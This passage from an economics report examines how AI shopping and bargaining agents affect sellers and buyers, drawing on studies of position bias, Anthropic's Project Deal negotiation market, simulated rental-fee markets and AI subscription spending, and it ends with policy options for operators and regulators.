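A product's position also affected the agents' choices. According to the study's statistical model, Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The figure was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller could therefore lose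 many of its orders overnight because a company it has no dealings with updated a model.

Sellers can also adapt to agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite a product's description to attract AI buyers. One rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average increase was 2.5 to 6 percentage points. Since the eight products' shares add up to 100%, the other seven combined lost as much as the rewritten one gained. If every seller used the same technique, most of the advantage would presumably disappear.

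The agents were also less likely to pick products labelled as sponsored. This could help small sellers who can't afford advertisements, and an operator would recover less of sellers' gains through advertising. The operator could respond by charging a higher commission or, where the law allows, by selling good positions without a label.

These models are more than a year old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, since newer models in the study followed instructions better and missed fewer bargains than older ones. But better models will not necessarily spread sales more widely. If millions of people make the same vague request, more capable agents might agree even more often on the best answer.

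AI search that sends people to many different sources may have the opposite effect. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that AI search broadened activity on the discussion site Reddit, with small and mid-sized communities gaining most. This result may not carry over to shopping, because people can visit several communities but usually buy only one product for a given need.

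### Agents that bargain

When two agents negotiate a price, every dollar one side saves comes from the other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a stronger agent gets better terms. The company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend on colleagues' unwanted belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

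Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

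Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. People with a weak agent may therefore not realise that they need a better one, and may not be able to make up for it with instructions.

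The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, so the size of the advantage may differ elsewhere. Even so, the experiment shows that in bargaining over price, unlike in translation, an agent's advantage depends on how it compares with the other side's agent. If cheap and expensive agents improve equally, people with cheap agents may do no better on price. They can still gain if better agents complete deals that would otherwise have failed.

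### Buyers who have no assistant

An assistant can also affect people who never deal with it. Suppose a car rental company needs $80 per customer to cover its costs. It advertises a rate of $70 and adds a $10 extra that customers can cancel online, though few remember to. Half of the customers then get an assistant that cancels the extra. The company now collects an average of $75 per customer, so it has to raise its advertised rate by $5, to $75. Customers with an assistant pay $75, and those without one pay $85, which is $5 more than before.

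Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated this kind of market to see whether sellers would adapt in that way. Language models played the 200 renters, their assistants and the six rental companies. The contracts included a refuelling charge, which a renter could avoid only by filling the tank, and a pre-selected extra that an assistant could cancel. Half the renters received an assistant, and the companies could change their rates and fees and make cancellation harder.

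When the companies could not respond, renters with an assistant that could cancel the extra for them saved $13.70 a day. When the companies could respond, the saving fell to $8.70. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from avoiding taxi fares, which renters without an assistant sometimes had to pay because they failed to complete a booking.

The companies raised their daily rates by $4.40 on average, but renters without an assistant did not clearly spend more. Their spending rose by $0.38 a day, with a 95% range from a fall of about $0.60 to a rise of about $1.30. Many companies had reduced or dropped the fees, and when a company drops a fee, renters without an assistant stop paying it too.

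When Huang and Xiao replaced the language models with simple rules, however, renters without an assistant ended up paying $3.60 more a day. They paid the same fees at first, about $12.70 a day, but the companies raised their daily rates by $9.60, more than twice as much as the language models had. In another version, a different language model played every role, fees were low from the start, and renters without an assistant saved $4.70. The simulations suggest that the risk to these renters depends on how much sellers earn from fees that only some customers avoid, and on how far sellers raise their rates when they lose that income.

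Real people may behave quite differently from the simulated renters, who read the terms on 82.5% of days. Huang and Xiao cite earlier research that found only 0.1% to 1% of real online shoppers open a licence agreement. The simulated renters failed mostly because they forgot to act on what they had read. Real companies may also defend profitable fees more stubbornly than language models do.

### Who can pay for a better agent

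In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) analysed card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9% paid for at least one major AI service in April 2026. The share was highest among younger people and those with higher incomes. Like the payment records for small firms, these data leave out free tools, so the gap in use may be smaller than the gap in payment.

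A subscription is also worth more to people who spend more. If a better agent saved a buyer 12% on every negotiable purchase, as in Anthropic's office market, someone on a $20 monthly plan would need to spend about $165 a month on such purchases to recover the cost. Someone who spent $1,000 would save $100 after paying for the plan. Most shop prices are fixed, so few people could save that much today, but the advantage for bigger spenders would grow if agents began negotiating rent, repairs or insurance.

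Competition between AI companies may keep good agents affordable. Nearly all the paying users in the study had plans that cost $30 a month or less. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price, often switch when a company releases a major new model, and increasingly treat the services as substitutes. The researchers expect consumers to keep much of the benefit unless models come to differ much more in quality. In bargaining, though, even a slightly better agent can be worth paying for, because the side that has it gets the better price.

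### What operators and regulators could do

An operator can turn a tool on by default, as the retailer did with refined queries, instead of leaving people to adopt it, as Airbnb did with its pricing tool. Defaults work best when the tool is reliable and people can easily go back to their own version. Sellers in the retailer's advertising experiment could not go back to theirs.

Default access to an assistant is not enough if companies can block it. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, assistants helped renters cancel the extra on time in 97% of rentals under normal conditions, but in at most 13% when a company accepted cancellations only by phone. Requiring companies to let customers cancel online would protect people with and without an assistant.

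Operators could also publish each tool's effect on different groups. The figures would need to include what each group sold or spent without the tool, because a percentage gain alone does not show whether market shares changed. Figures for sellers should also include fees and advertising costs, since a shop whose sales rise by 5% is no better off if it spends the whole increase on advertising. For buyers, the total price paid by people without an assistant matters at least as much as the saving for people with one.

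An operator can find out whether a tool makes a market larger by randomising whole markets. In the zip sellers example, it could give the tool to no shops in some product categories, half the shops in others and every shop in the rest. Shops without the tool might get 9 orders a week in the half-covered categories and 10 in those where nobody has it. The tenth order would then have gone to a shop with the tool. Total orders in the fully covered categories would show whether the market had grown.

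Such experiments give much less precise estimates for the same number of participants. The retailer's search test included 1.8 million shoppers but only three languages, so randomising by language would have left three units to compare. There are more product categories, but shoppers move between them, and an operator would have to keep close substitutes such as zips and press studs in the same unit. The operator would also have to run the experiment for months, because sellers need time to change their prices and new shops need time to open.
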